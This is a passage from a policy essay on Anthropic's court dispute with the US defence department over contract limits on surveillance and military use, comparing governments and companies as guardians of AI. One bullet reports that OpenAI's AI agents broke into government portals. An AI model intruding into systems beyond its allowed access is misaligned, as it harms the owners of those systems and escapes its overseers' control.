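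In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department's position has a serious democratic argument in its favour. Elected officials answer to Congress, the courts and voters for how the armed forces fight, whereas Anthropic is unelected. But "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not caught up with technology. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into detailed records of millions of people's lives.

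The rulings show that the department would not let a supplier's contract prohibit mass surveillance, but they do not establish that it planned any. The people it might watch therefore have to rely on the law and on officials being careful. This position is compatible with the November pledge with China, because the department can accept human involvement in military decisions while refusing to let a company demand it.

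### Companies as guardians

Private developers do not pass the four tests any more easily than governments:

- Purpose. They have investors to satisfy. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.
- Candour. Outsiders often depend on a company's own account of its models, and Anthropic and the government described the same refusals very differently.
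- Care. Companies hold the private conversations of very large numbers of people, though they have no police force to use against them.
- Control. As Veja reports, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act online with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. Reports of similar incidents at other laboratories followed.

Anthropic's limits also allowed much military work. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the armed forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The company was defending two specific limits, which later managers could give up.

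A company's power to refuse is therefore most useful as one check among several, like the separate authorities in Deudney's republics. A government and a supplier with different interests are less likely to abuse a system together than either is alone. But this check works only if the law protects a company that refuses, and if the government can't buy a similar model from a willing competitor.
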